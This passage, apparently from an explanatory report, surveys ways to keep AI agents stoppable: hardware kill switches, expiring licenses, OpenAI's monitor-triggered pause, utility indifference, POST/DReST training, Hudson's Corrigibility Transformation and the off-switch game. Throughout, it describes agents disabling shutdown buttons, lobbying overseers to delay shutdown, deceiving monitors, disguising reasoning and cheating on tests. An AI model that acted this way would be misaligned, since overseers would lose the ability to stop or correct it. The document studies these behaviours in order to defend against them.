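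The estimates in these papers were hopeful. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year, and CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Ansari reviewed twenty such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) and rated hardware off-switches as still requiring research and development, meaning plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari also cites an estimate that it would take four further years for enough chips in use to have the feature. If chipmakers started now and everything went to plan, they would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. Until then, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, any such scheme would miss a significant part of the world's computing capacity, because chips already sold will keep working.

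The technical obstacles are considerable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop with hardware security researchers, lists protection against physical tampering among the open problems. But the chipmakers' attitude may matter more. NVIDIA objects in *No backdoors no kill switches no spyware* that kill switches create single points of failure and break basic principles of cybersecurity. The objection has some merit. Petrie acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would be permanently disabled, and recommends keeping backups in several places. An ordinary off switch doesn't carry this risk, because everything keeps running if the switch is lost. Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative because many states would refuse to depend on whoever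 holds the key, a question for a later section.

American legislation has so far focused on tracking chips instead. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where advanced chips are and notify the government of suspected diversion. A Senate version of the annual defence bill includes the act, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. NVIDIA will require certain foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Tracking can help a regulator identify whose license to withhold, but it does not by itself stop a chip from running.

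A lapsed license can slow a chip instead of switching it off. Ansari describes a proposal from the research institute RAND under which a chip without a license falls back to 1% of its performance. Finer settings may be possible. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an NVIDIA A100 chip and found that restricting parts of its memory system to an eighth of normal could cut the speed of typical AI workloads by up to 80%. They prefer this to a full shutdown, which also stops harmless work on the same chip. Their design slows the chip only after someone or something detects a problem and sends a trigger, but a lapsed license could serve as the trigger. This would make an accidental lapse less disruptive, but it would also make a deliberate one less effective, since an accounts agent running at a fifth of its normal speed can still pay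 the wrong supplier.

### How long should a license last?

The firm can use expiring permission without special chips. It can set an expiry time on the kernel's authorization, or on the digital key that the agent's program uses to reach the bank. It then has to choose how long each license lasts. If a license lasts 24 hours, and the bookkeeper renews it at nine o'clock but loses confidence in the agent at five past, the agent can keep making payments for almost another day. She would also press the off switch, but if it failed, she could have to wait up to the full length of the license for the payments to stop.

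A shorter license reduces that delay but creates more occasions for an accidental stop. Let q be the chance that one attempt at renewal fails although the bookkeeper wants the agent to continue, k the number of attempts allowed for each license, and n the number of licenses in a year. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one false stop in the year is

1 − (1 − q^k)^n.

With a 1% failure rate, one attempt a day gives 1 − 0.99^365, or about 97%, so the firm should expect to lose its payments at least once, and on average between three and four times. If the system makes three attempts at each day's renewal, all three have to fail, which happens once in a million days, and the chance of a false stop within the year falls to about 0.04%. Hourly licenses need 8,760 renewals a year instead of 365:

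| License | Attempts per license | Longest run after the last renewal | Chance of a false stop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | 24 hours | 97% |
| 24 hours | 3 | 24 hours | 0.04% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 hour | practically certain, about 88 expected |
| 1 hour | 3 | 1 hour | 0.9% |

On these figures, hourly licenses with three attempts look well worth using. They cut the longest overrun from a day to an hour, and the firm would have a false stop about once a century.

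These figures assume that renewal attempts fail independently, which they seldom do. If the office connection is down at nine, it is probably still down at five past. Suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that defeats every attempt that day, such as an outage at the licensing server or the bookkeeper being ill. Then all three attempts fail on one day in a thousand, and the yearly chance of a false stop with daily licenses rises from 0.04% to about 31%. More attempts of the same kind would hardly help. The firm would need a different route for some of them, such as a second person on another network.

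Shared causes of failure affect hourly licenses more because the renewal attempts are closer together. A two-hour outage will end an hourly license, whereas a daily license survives if one of its attempts falls outside the outage. Petrie suggests licenses valid for days, which would give an owner cut off from the authorizer time to use a satellite link or bring the licenses on a storage device. Licenses that long make sense for a data centre full of expensive chips, but they would be a bad choice for an agent that can empty a bank account within hours.

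Hourly renewal is also impractical, because nobody will click a button every hour, day and night, for a year. The firm would sooner or later automate the clicks, and renewal would no longer show that a person consents. Two layers can avoid this. A server outside the agent's reach renews a short technical license every few minutes, and the server's own authority lasts a day and can be renewed only by a person. If that person is absent, the agent may run for up to a day, but it stops within minutes if the server goes down or someone tells the server to stop renewing, even if the agent has blocked every command sent to it.

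### What a renewal does not show

A dead man's switch responds only to whether someone has renewed the authorization, so the agent's behaviour affects the switch only if it affects the person responsible for renewal. *Resourced Authority* (2026) models how a group might govern a deployed agent. A signed license carries a computing budget and an expiry, and the device halts when the budget is used up or the license expires. The hardware can meter the computation and enforce the limit, but it cannot judge whether the agent has done harm. In the model, people and procedures outside the device make that judgment.

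The bookkeeper can keep a bad agent running with valid licenses. She may be too busy to check its work. She may also have been deceived, for instance if she relies each morning on a summary that the agent writes. Someone may threaten her or offer her a share of the diverted payments. In all of these cases the signature is genuine, the timer resets and the switch works as designed. She could guard against deception by checking the bank's own statement, which the agent doesn't write, before she renews. Requiring two people to sign would make it harder for an attacker to succeed with threats or bribes, though it adds another way for a renewal to fail.

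### A clock that starts with an alert

OpenAI adopted a conditional mechanism similar to a dead man's switch in August 2026, after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that follow a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that models process. The monitors pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for behavior such as unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a top-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. If these teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

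The rule applies to reinforcement learning and to evaluations in which models use tools, for all models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities, the monitoring covers every use that involves tools.

Like a dead man's switch, the rule treats doubt as a reason to stop. Ordinarily, staff would investigate and stop the run once they had found something wrong. Under this rule, uncertainty after half an hour counts in favour of stopping, so an agent cannot gain time by leaving a confusing trail. The rule also partly makes up for the main weakness of a license, because the agent's own actions start the clock.

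But the half hour starts only if the monitors notice a problem, so an agent that deceives them can run indefinitely, whereas a license would at least lapse when no one renewed it. The investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Even when the monitoring raises a concern, the half hour does not begin until OpenAI sends the alert, which it aims to do within 30 minutes. A run could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone met the targets.

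The other difference is what happens when staff do nothing. Fortune reports that the new procedures call for the teams to pause the run immediately. OpenAI's own wording is softer, but both versions require people to act. If the page reaches nobody, or the teams argue past the deadline, the published rule has no mechanism to stop the run. A true dead man's switch would pause the run automatically at the thirtieth minute unless an authorized person had sent a signed statement that the alarm was false.

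An automatic pause would also cause some false stops. If the monitors raised one false alarm a day and staff failed to clear 1% of them in time, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year would again be 97%. For a training run, though, a needless pause mostly leaves expensive chips idle until someone has looked into the alarm. OpenAI had just paused some of its training for two weeks. Three or four needless interruptions a year would be minor compared with that, and worth accepting for a stop that does not depend on anyone answering a page.

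## Designing agents that do not care whether they are shut down

Locks and expiring licenses take away an agent's means of resisting a stop. Thornley proposes removing its motive instead, because taking away the means is difficult and costly. The accounts agent needs e-mail, a browser and bank access to do its job, and it could misuse any of them to keep itself running. If it had no reason to do so, it could safely keep these tools.

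The most direct approach is to train the agent to do what people want, or at least to be averse to resisting them. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, expects these to be the first and second lines of defence but thinks training may well miss both targets, partly because what counts as resistance depends on human preferences. Training would have to teach the agent that manipulating its user into keeping it on is resistance, but being kept on because it does good work is not. An agent that does not care whether it is shut down would not need to learn this distinction.

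### Utility indifference

Utility indifference gives the agent the same score whether or not someone presses the button, by adding a compensation term to the score for shutting down. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, credits Stuart Armstrong with the insight that designers need not work out the right amount beforehand, since the agent can compute it at the moment of the press. Let V_N be the value the agent would then expect from carrying on as normal, and V_S the value it expects from shutting down. The compensation is

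C = V_N − V_S,

so shutting down is now worth V_S + C, which equals V_N.

C is only a number in the agent's calculation, so nobody actually pays the agent anything. C doesn't change how the agent acts after the button is pressed, because by then it is fixed, and adding the same number to every remaining option does not change which is best.

Suppose that running is worth 10 to the accounts agent, shutdown is worth 0, and the shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed. Suppose also that disabling the button reduces the agent's utility by 1, as does repairing a broken one.

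| What the agent does | Value without compensation | Value with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a working button alone | 5 | 10 |
| Disables a working button | 9 | 9 |
| Leaves a broken button alone | 10 | 10 |
| Repairs a broken button | 4 | 9 |

Without compensation, the agent disables the button because 9 is more than 5. With compensation, it leaves the button alone, even if disabling it would cost only a cent. But it will not spend a cent on repairs, because a working button is worth no more to it than a broken one. It also will not warn the bookkeeper if writing the message takes any effort. It therefore fails Soares and colleagues' third condition for corrigibility.

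Something other than the agent has to maintain the button, and a structural lock can do this. A program outside the agent could test the connection to the button every minute and withdraw the agent's permission to pay if the test fails. Holtman suggests a similar mechanism that is in effect a dead man's switch. A process in the agent's core checks that a remote operations centre keeps sending signed permission to work as normal. If the permission stops arriving, the process responds as if the button had been pressed. A broken connection therefore stops the agent, so shutdown no longer depends on the agent repairing it. Holtman relies on the agent to protect this process because the agent has an incentive to preserve its own reward function. A firm with a kernel like ARYA Labs' could instead run the process in the kernel, out of the agent's reach.

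The lock also has to ensure that tampering reduces the agent's output. In one of Holtman's simulations, the compensated agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it would have reduced that step's output by 1%. When tampering made no difference to output, the agent might tamper or leave the button alone. When tampering raised output by 1%, the agent always pressed or disabled the button. An accounts agent could have the same incentive to tamper, without any hostility to the bookkeeper, if deleting the program that listens for her stop command would free some disk space.

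If the compensation falls short by e and the button has a probability p of being pressed, the agent will give up as much as pe in utility to disable it. In the example, a shortfall of 1 would make the agent willing to give up as much as 0.5. If the compensation is too generous, the agent will give up utility to get the button pressed.

### Safe interruptibility

Interrupting an agent that learns by trial and error can teach it to avoid interruptions. Suppose the bookkeeper halts the accounts agent during training whenever it is about to pay a large invoice. The agent gets no reward for large invoices, so it may learn to ignore them, or to pay them when she is out.

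In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong sought to design an agent that obeys interruptions but still learns what it would have learned without them. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes their solution as a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that pursues the original goal unless the agent receives a shutdown signal. The solution requires a model of the world that includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signal. It therefore suits a simple learner that does not know it can be switched off, but does not cover an agent that knows about its shutdown mechanism.

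*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that the difference between people overriding an agent and the agent choosing to shut down matters during training, when designers must decide how the learning process should treat interventions. After training, what matters is whether the policy evades shutdown. Safe interruptibility can therefore prevent one cause of resistance, but it is not a complete solution for an agent that can reason about its own shutdown.

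### Holtman's corrigibility layer

Holtman applies compensation to an agent that does model its own shutdown and could change its own reward function. He tests it in a simulated car factory, where the agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button to end petrol production, each new petrol car earns −2. They will press it at the end of the sixth step unless the agent uses some of its capacity to lobby them, which reduces its output by one car per step.

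Without compensation, the agent lobbied to delay the press whenever lobbying had any effect. When one step of lobbying delayed the press by at least a step and a half, the press never came within the factory's 25 steps. Holtman tried to remove the incentive by hand, raising the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent stopped lobbying at a reward of 2, but it lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and an earlier one at 2.5. With the computed compensation, it did not lobby, however effective lobbying was.

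The compensated agent plans roughly as if nobody will ever press the button, even when it can predict the press exactly. In one run it spent the last step before the press improving a petrol line it never used again. The accounts agent might likewise buy a year's subscription to invoicing software an hour before a shutdown it knows is coming.

An agent that does not care whether the button is pressed also may not preserve the equipment it will need afterwards. In another simulation, the agent could give up one petrol car to save its ability to build electric ones. It declined, and soon after the press it had nothing left to build with. Holtman's layer therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's prospects for useful work after a press would fall below a set minimum. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car. But the penalty depends only on what the agent could do after a press,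 so a broken button would not trigger it.

Holtman proves that an agent with this layer behaves as its normal goal requires before the button press and as its shutdown goal requires afterwards. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent can always keep its reward function intact, and Holtman explicitly excludes hostile environments. In one of his examples, an unstoppable weasel chews through the wiring of the agent's core and scrambles its goal. In another, a cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its own compensation term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, then lobbies to delay the button press.

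A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raised this bribe to more than 5,000 cars. However, a penalty that large can make the agent devote many resources to guarding against remote dangers such as meteorites, or give in to threats that are barely credible. Holtman concludes that no design can be corrigible in every possible universe. For a firm, the more relevant equivalent of the cat is an outsider who can reach the agent's code, which is another reason to keep the code behind a lock.

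### Why any preference about shutdown is a problem

Compensation is meant to hold the agent at the exact point where running and shutting down are worth the same. A theorem from Thornley's *The shutdown problem* explains why this point matters so much. It concerns an agent that can try to prevent a button press, leave the button alone, or try to cause a press. In Thorstad's account, the theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

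1. Menu-independence: its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Monotonicity: of two gambles between the same outcomes, it favours the one with the higher chance of the outcome it prefers.
4. Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: it does not mind moving probability between outcomes that it ranks as equal.
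5. Backward induction: it predicts what it would choose later and uses those predictions to choose now.
6. Indifference to attempted button manipulation: it does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one.

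In the proof, all three actions lead to the same two prospects, but with different odds. Working backwards, the agent predicts prospect U if the button stays unpressed and prospect P if someone presses it. Because the agent does not care how it reached a prospect, each prospect is equally good whichever action came before it. Suppose U is worth 10 and P is worth 0, and that the chance of a press is 10% if the agent tries to prevent it, 50% if it does nothing and 90% if it tries to cause it. The three actions are then worth 9, 5 and 1. If P were the better prospect, the order would reverse. Thorstad disputes only the sixth assumption, arguing that agents who care about human preferences are unlikely to meet it. A later section covers this objection.

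If the theorem applies, an agent is safe only if it has no preference between the two prospects, and for most agents this state is fragile. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, a slight improvement to the long run will make it prefer the long one. Thornley calls this a knife edge. It results from complete preferences, which the theorems that predict it assume. Roughly, an agent's preferences are complete if it can rank any two options, even if only as equal. Utility indifference is meant to keep the agent indifferent by recalculating the compensation. Thornley instead proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, so that no improvement to either run, however large, makes the agent prefer one to the other.

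### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley calls the remedy POST, short for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here describes only behaviour, so the agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

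Suppose the accounts agent might run for one day or for five. It prefers a five-day run in which it pays 300 invoices to one in which it pays 200. But it has no preference between a one-day run in which it pays 50 and either five-day run, and that would still be true if the 300 became 3,000. Giving each run a single score can't represent these preferences, because the one-day run would need the same score as both five-day runs, whose scores differ. Thornley finds this pattern unremarkable in people. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either of them.

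*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* also arrives at incomplete preferences, but it starts from what people want the agent to do. The agent should make sacrifices to get a better outcome if nobody presses the button, and to get a better outcome if somebody does, but never to change whether somebody presses it. No complete ranking of outcomes produces this behaviour.

Thornley derives from POST and some further conditions that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. It acts roughly as a person might if they were certain that nothing could change their chance of dying at any moment. Suppose the accounts agent scores 4 in a short run and 10 in a long run if it leaves the button alone, and the two runs are equally likely. Blocking the button cuts the chance of a short run to one in ten but lowers the score by one point in either case, to 3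 or 9. The expected score is 7 for leaving the button alone and 8.4 for blocking it, so an ordinary maximizer would block. The neutral agent compares short runs with short runs and long runs with long runs. It leaves the button alone because doing so scores higher in both comparisons.

This reasoning holds whatever the points measure. In Thornley's example, an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips would still not spend resources to avoid shutdown if its preferences satisfied POST. The proposal's main attraction is that it could work even when the rest of the agent's training has failed. But a neutral agent will not spend resources to make a short run more likely either, so it has no more reason than a compensated agent to repair a broken shutdown button.

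*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises a further worry, known as trammelling. Say the shutdown button is not pressed in outcomes A1 and A2, is pressed in outcome B, and A2 is better than A1. The agent could cause a press in some cases that would otherwise end in A1, and prevent one in equally many cases that would otherwise end in B, so that those end in A2 instead. The overall chance of a press would stay the same, and the agent would get A2 more often. But the agent, rather than the bookkeeper, would now decide when a press happened.

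In the discussion under that post, Thornley replies that resisting shutdown uses up resources, so the agent does worse at every possible shutdown time than it could have. Thornley would train the agent to reject any option that does worse at every such time. Trammelling may create preferences where the agent had none, but Thornley thinks it cannot overturn a preference the agent already has. This is a good reply as long as resistance uses up resources. If tampering ever uses none or brings a net gain, the argument fails, just as Holtman's did.

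### Training for neutrality

An agent given an ordinary reward for finished work learns to choose whichever run yields more reward. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) proposed a different reward, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. The agent plays a series of short episodes in surroundings that look identical, and its reward falls if it keeps choosing runs of the same length. Because it cannot see or remember which lengths it chose before, it cannot alternate between them, so its best strategy is to choose at random.

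In episode i, a coin of value c earns

(c / m) × λ^(n − (i − 1)/k),

where m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available, n is how often it has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the short run in all of its first four episodes. In the fifth, collecting everything in another short run earns 0.81, and collecting everything in a long run earns about 1.23. Dividing by m means that a long run earns no more than a short one simply because it contains more coins.

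Two measures show whether the training has worked. Let L be the length of the run and C the value of the coins collected. Then

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l),

where the sums cover all available lengths l, and the maximum is the most that any policy could expect to collect in a run of that length. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is 1 if it collects as much as possible in whatever length of run it has chosen.

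Thornley, Roman and colleagues found that simple agents learned to score well on both Neutrality and Usefulness in gridworlds, small simulated mazes in which the agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. Networks trained with two standard learning algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for Neutrality and 0.74 for Usefulness in mazes they had not seen before. Their Usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than that of networks given an ordinary reward, which surprised the researchers.

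These Neutrality scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that chose one of two lengths nearly four times in five in every maze would still score about 0.75. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the language models in the study, scored 0.71 before any DReST training, a score that *Towards Shutdownable Agents* treats as far short of neutral.

The results were stronger for the language models. Cullen and colleagues trained Llama and another small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered two short runs and two long runs, with one good and one bad option of each length. On new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run fell from 99.5% to 49%, and Llama's fell from 79% to 50%. Both models almost always chose the better run of whichever length they picked.

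The bookkeeper, however, needs an agent that will not accept a lower score to change when it stops. Thornley's proposal relies on the hypothesis that training an agent to choose randomly between run lengths will also produce this behavior. Cullen and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 500 prompts in which a model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. The training prompts had included no such gambles.

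| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Prompts on which influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% and 30% | 59% and 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% and 23% | 53% and 0% |

This is evidence for the hypothesis, because the models were trained only to choose at random, yet they became less likely to give something up to influence their shutdown. How much protection this gives depends on how the agent picks its actions. If it always takes its most likely option, it will almost never make that sacrifice. Language models often sample from their probabilities instead. An agent that does this, with an independent 30% chance of making the sacrifice on each occasion, has a 97% chance of making it at least once in ten occasions.

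Further tests suggested that Qwen had learned roughly the intended rule. Llama had learned a cruder one, and tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so raised its score at every length. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model was told explicitly in its prompts that it could influence a human overseer, and training reduced the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%. In all of these experiments the models chose between described options, so it is still unknown whether a trained agent would behave the same way with a real button and real tools.

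POST also guarantees nothing about helper programs. In the discussion posted with *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that a POST-agent would create other agents if this looked useful enough at every run length. Exact copies would be neutral too, and the agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing. The bookkeeper would still have to find the helpers before she could stop them.

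### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse than their Usefulness scores suggest. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 10. An agent that always takes the long run collects 10 coins. A neutral agent takes each run half the time and collects 5.5 on average. Yet both have a Usefulness of 1, because each collects everything available in the length of run it takes:

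Always long: 1 × 10/10 = 1

Neutral: ½ × 1/1 + ½ × 10/10 = 1

If the long run yielded 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would collect 500.5 on average and still score 1. When there are two possible run lengths, it always averages at least half of what the better run yields. That share would fall to about a tenth if there were ten lengths and only the longest yielded much.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who argues against paying taxes because keeping the money is better whether or not they go to jail. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does its best for each possible length of its run but ignores that it could have run longer. Thorstad considers this a high safety tax (performance given up for safety) and thinks developers should first establish that the danger justifies it.

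In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues grant that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness than their own definition is. But to do well on that measure in their mazes, an agent would have to choose the longer run every time. It would then have a preference about when it shuts down, which could lead a more capable agent to resist. They chose their definition to avoid rewarding this. They also report that DReST training takes little extra computation, but they measure the benefit in Usefulness, so this does not answer Thorstad.

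Thorstad is right that a perfect Usefulness score doesn't show that neutrality has no drawbacks. However, in the coin example the agent decides how long it runs, and the bookkeeper wants to keep that decision for herself. If she wants the ten coins, she can set the agent to run for longer, and a neutral agent will then do its best with the time. The loss is more serious when an agent ought to look after its own operation. If running out of power counts as shutdown, a neutral agent halfway through the payroll would make no effort to ask someone to plug in the computer. A firm can avoid much of this loss by having people or other software keep the agent running, but it has to plan for that.

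### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson claims to remove the motive to resist without this loss of performance. The method covers changes to an agent's goal as well as shutdown, which Hudson treats as a kind of goal update. It converts an existing goal into a new one in four steps:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse any update, so that each action comes with a choice between accepting and refusing.
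2. For each action, estimate how well the original goal would do, now and later, if the agent took that action and refused updates.
3. Reward the agent with this estimate as soon as it chooses the action, whether it accepts updates or refuses them, and give it no stake in later rewards.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

As a formula, the reward for an action a is

R = Q(a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q(a, refuse) if it does not,

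where Q is the estimate from the second step. It may seem strange to make an agent stoppable by letting it refuse. But once refusing is free, the agent has no reason to pay for sabotage, so its resistance reduces to a single yes-or-no choice, and the bonus settles that choice in favour of yes.

With the numbers from the earlier example and a bonus of 0.1, the options are worth:

| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
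|---|---|---|
| Carries on and refuses a stop | 10 | 10 |
| Carries on and accepts a stop | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disables the button and refuses a stop | 9 | 9 |
| Disables the button and accepts a stop | 9 | 9.1 |

The best option is now to carry on working and accept a stop if one comes. The agent still works towards future results because the estimate includes them, but it gains nothing later from having survived. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept a stop, whether or not anyone sends a command. A large bonus for obeying stop commands would work less well, because the agent might misbehave to receive more of them.

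Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible in the narrower sense that it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through designated channels. The proof covers any original goal that does not value its own survival for its own sake, and it shows that the transformation does not reduce performance until someone requests an update. The transformed agent would also collect all ten coins in Thorstad's example, provided that lengthening the run is an ordinary part of the task and not a way of blocking a stop. Hudson notes that this design, like the others, requires tampering to carry at least a small penalty. It also gives the agent no reason to repair the button, because the estimates are made as if the agent could refuse every stop.

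The restriction to designated channels matters a great deal for a firm that also uses a lock. In Hudson's first gridworld experiment, one kind of tile sent shutdown signals through a designated channel and another kind did not. The agent was meant to accept the first and disable the second. Disabling the second makes sense if the signal comes from an intruder, but would be dangerous if it came from the bookkeeper pulling the plug in an emergency. Designers would have to designate every route by which a legitimate stop might arrive, including the kernel's halt and the lapse of a license, and train the agent to value its actions as if it could refuse those too.

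In that experiment, agents trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while those trained in other ways almost never did. In a second experiment, the update changed which fruit the agent should pick. Agents trained on the transformed goal did best, but those given a large reward for accepting updates did about as well.

Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the instructions also gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none. They still cheated about 92% of the time, as expected, because the transformation changes only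 an agent's attitude to being stopped. The result is encouraging, but it shows only that these models followed a goal described in a prompt, which does not guarantee compliance. It does not show that training would instil the goal.

An extended version of the transformation also penalizes creating agents that would not accept updates. It assumes that designers can list the actions that create such agents, but Hudson leaves a full definition of them to later work. For now, the extension gives the bookkeeper little assurance that a stop will reach every helper program.

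Hudson criticizes POST for the loss of performance and because a POST-agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose the bookkeeper has ordered the agent to stop at five o'clock, and the order has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The agent can spend its last minutes handing over its records, which is worth 1 if it stops at five, or starting next month's payments, which is worth 100 if it survives and nothing otherwise. The expected value is about 1 for handing over the records and 0.0001 for starting the payments. But an agent that ignores how likely each run length is might give both run lengths equal weight, which would make the records worth 0.5 and the payments 50.

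The agent in this example has not resisted the stop, so the criticism weakens Thornley's claim, which concerns only shutdown, less than it would weaken a claim of full corrigibility. But the bookkeeper would still find a half-finished payment run at five o'clock. Hudson's agent has a similar weakness before it receives a command, because it makes its estimates on the assumption that it will refuse every update. If she mentions that she plans to stop it at five, it too may start next month's payments. It does better once the command arrives through a designated channel, because it then accepts the stop and has no further plans to pursue. With either agent, she would be wise to have the records handed over well before five.

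## Designing agents that defer to the human who can stop them

A compensated or neutral agent leaves the off switch alone because it gains nothing by touching it. Stuart Russell and several colleagues proposed an agent that gains by keeping the switch working. Its goal is to do what people want, but it is unsure what that is. If the accounts agent knows it may have misjudged the bookkeeper's wishes, her decision to stop it is evidence that it was about to make a mistake, so it does better by letting her decide.

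### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. It moves first and has three options:

1. act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U;
2. switch itself off, which yields 0;
3. propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it, yielding U, or switches the robot off, yielding 0.

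The robot tries to maximize the human's utility, U, but knows only how likely each value of U is. The human cannot fully write down her preferences, but she can judge, at least roughly, whether a proposed action is good.

Suppose the accounts agent is considering an unusual payment. With probability 0.8 it is proper and worth 10 to the firm, and with probability 0.2 it is fraudulent and worth −20. Paying at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the bookkeeper always judges correctly, deferring to her yields 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she approves the proper payments and blocks the fraudulent ones. The agent gains 4 by deferring, which is the average loss from fraud that she prevents.

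Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human is rational, meaning that she allows an action exactly when it does not harm her, the robot never loses by deferring. It strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

The result depends on the agent believing that her decision is related to the value of the action. If she pressed the switch at random three times in ten, deferring would yield only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so the agent would do better to bypass her and get 4.

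Real bookkeepers fall between these extremes. Suppose she errs at rate e in both directions, blocking proper payments and approving fraudulent ones equally often. Deferring then yields

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

This is at least 4 only while e is at most one third. More generally, if p is the chance that the action is good, G the gain if it is good and L the loss if it is bad, and acting at once beats switching off, the agent defers only while

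e ≤ (1 − p)L / (pG + (1 − p)L).

As the agent becomes more confident, it tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Chance that the payment is proper | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

An agent certain that the payment is worth 10 never gains by deferring to a fallible human. Sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the toddler's reach. But an agent that is wrongly certain will also have no reason to defer to the bookkeeper, who might have prevented its mistake.

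A single error rate is a simplification, since people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The original paper models this by having the human allow an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, the bookkeeper would block 27% of proper payments but approve only 12% of fraudulent ones. Deferring would yield about 5.4, so the agent would still ask. As β rises, her chance of approving any payment approaches 50%, and the value of deferring falls towards 2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

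In practice, an agent needs to represent its uncertainty about what the human wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a machine-learning model uses the preferences a human communicates to estimate what she wants. If she is not fully rational, the agent will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences. A model that produces a single best estimate, with no measure of uncertainty, puts the agent in the last row of the table.

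Where its assumptions hold, the off-switch game secures the non-interference link, and the agent also complies when the human refuses, but only if the decision link is already good enough. A stop channel is most needed when something has gone wrong, which can include the agent misjudging the bookkeeper.

### Why uncertainty does not guarantee deference

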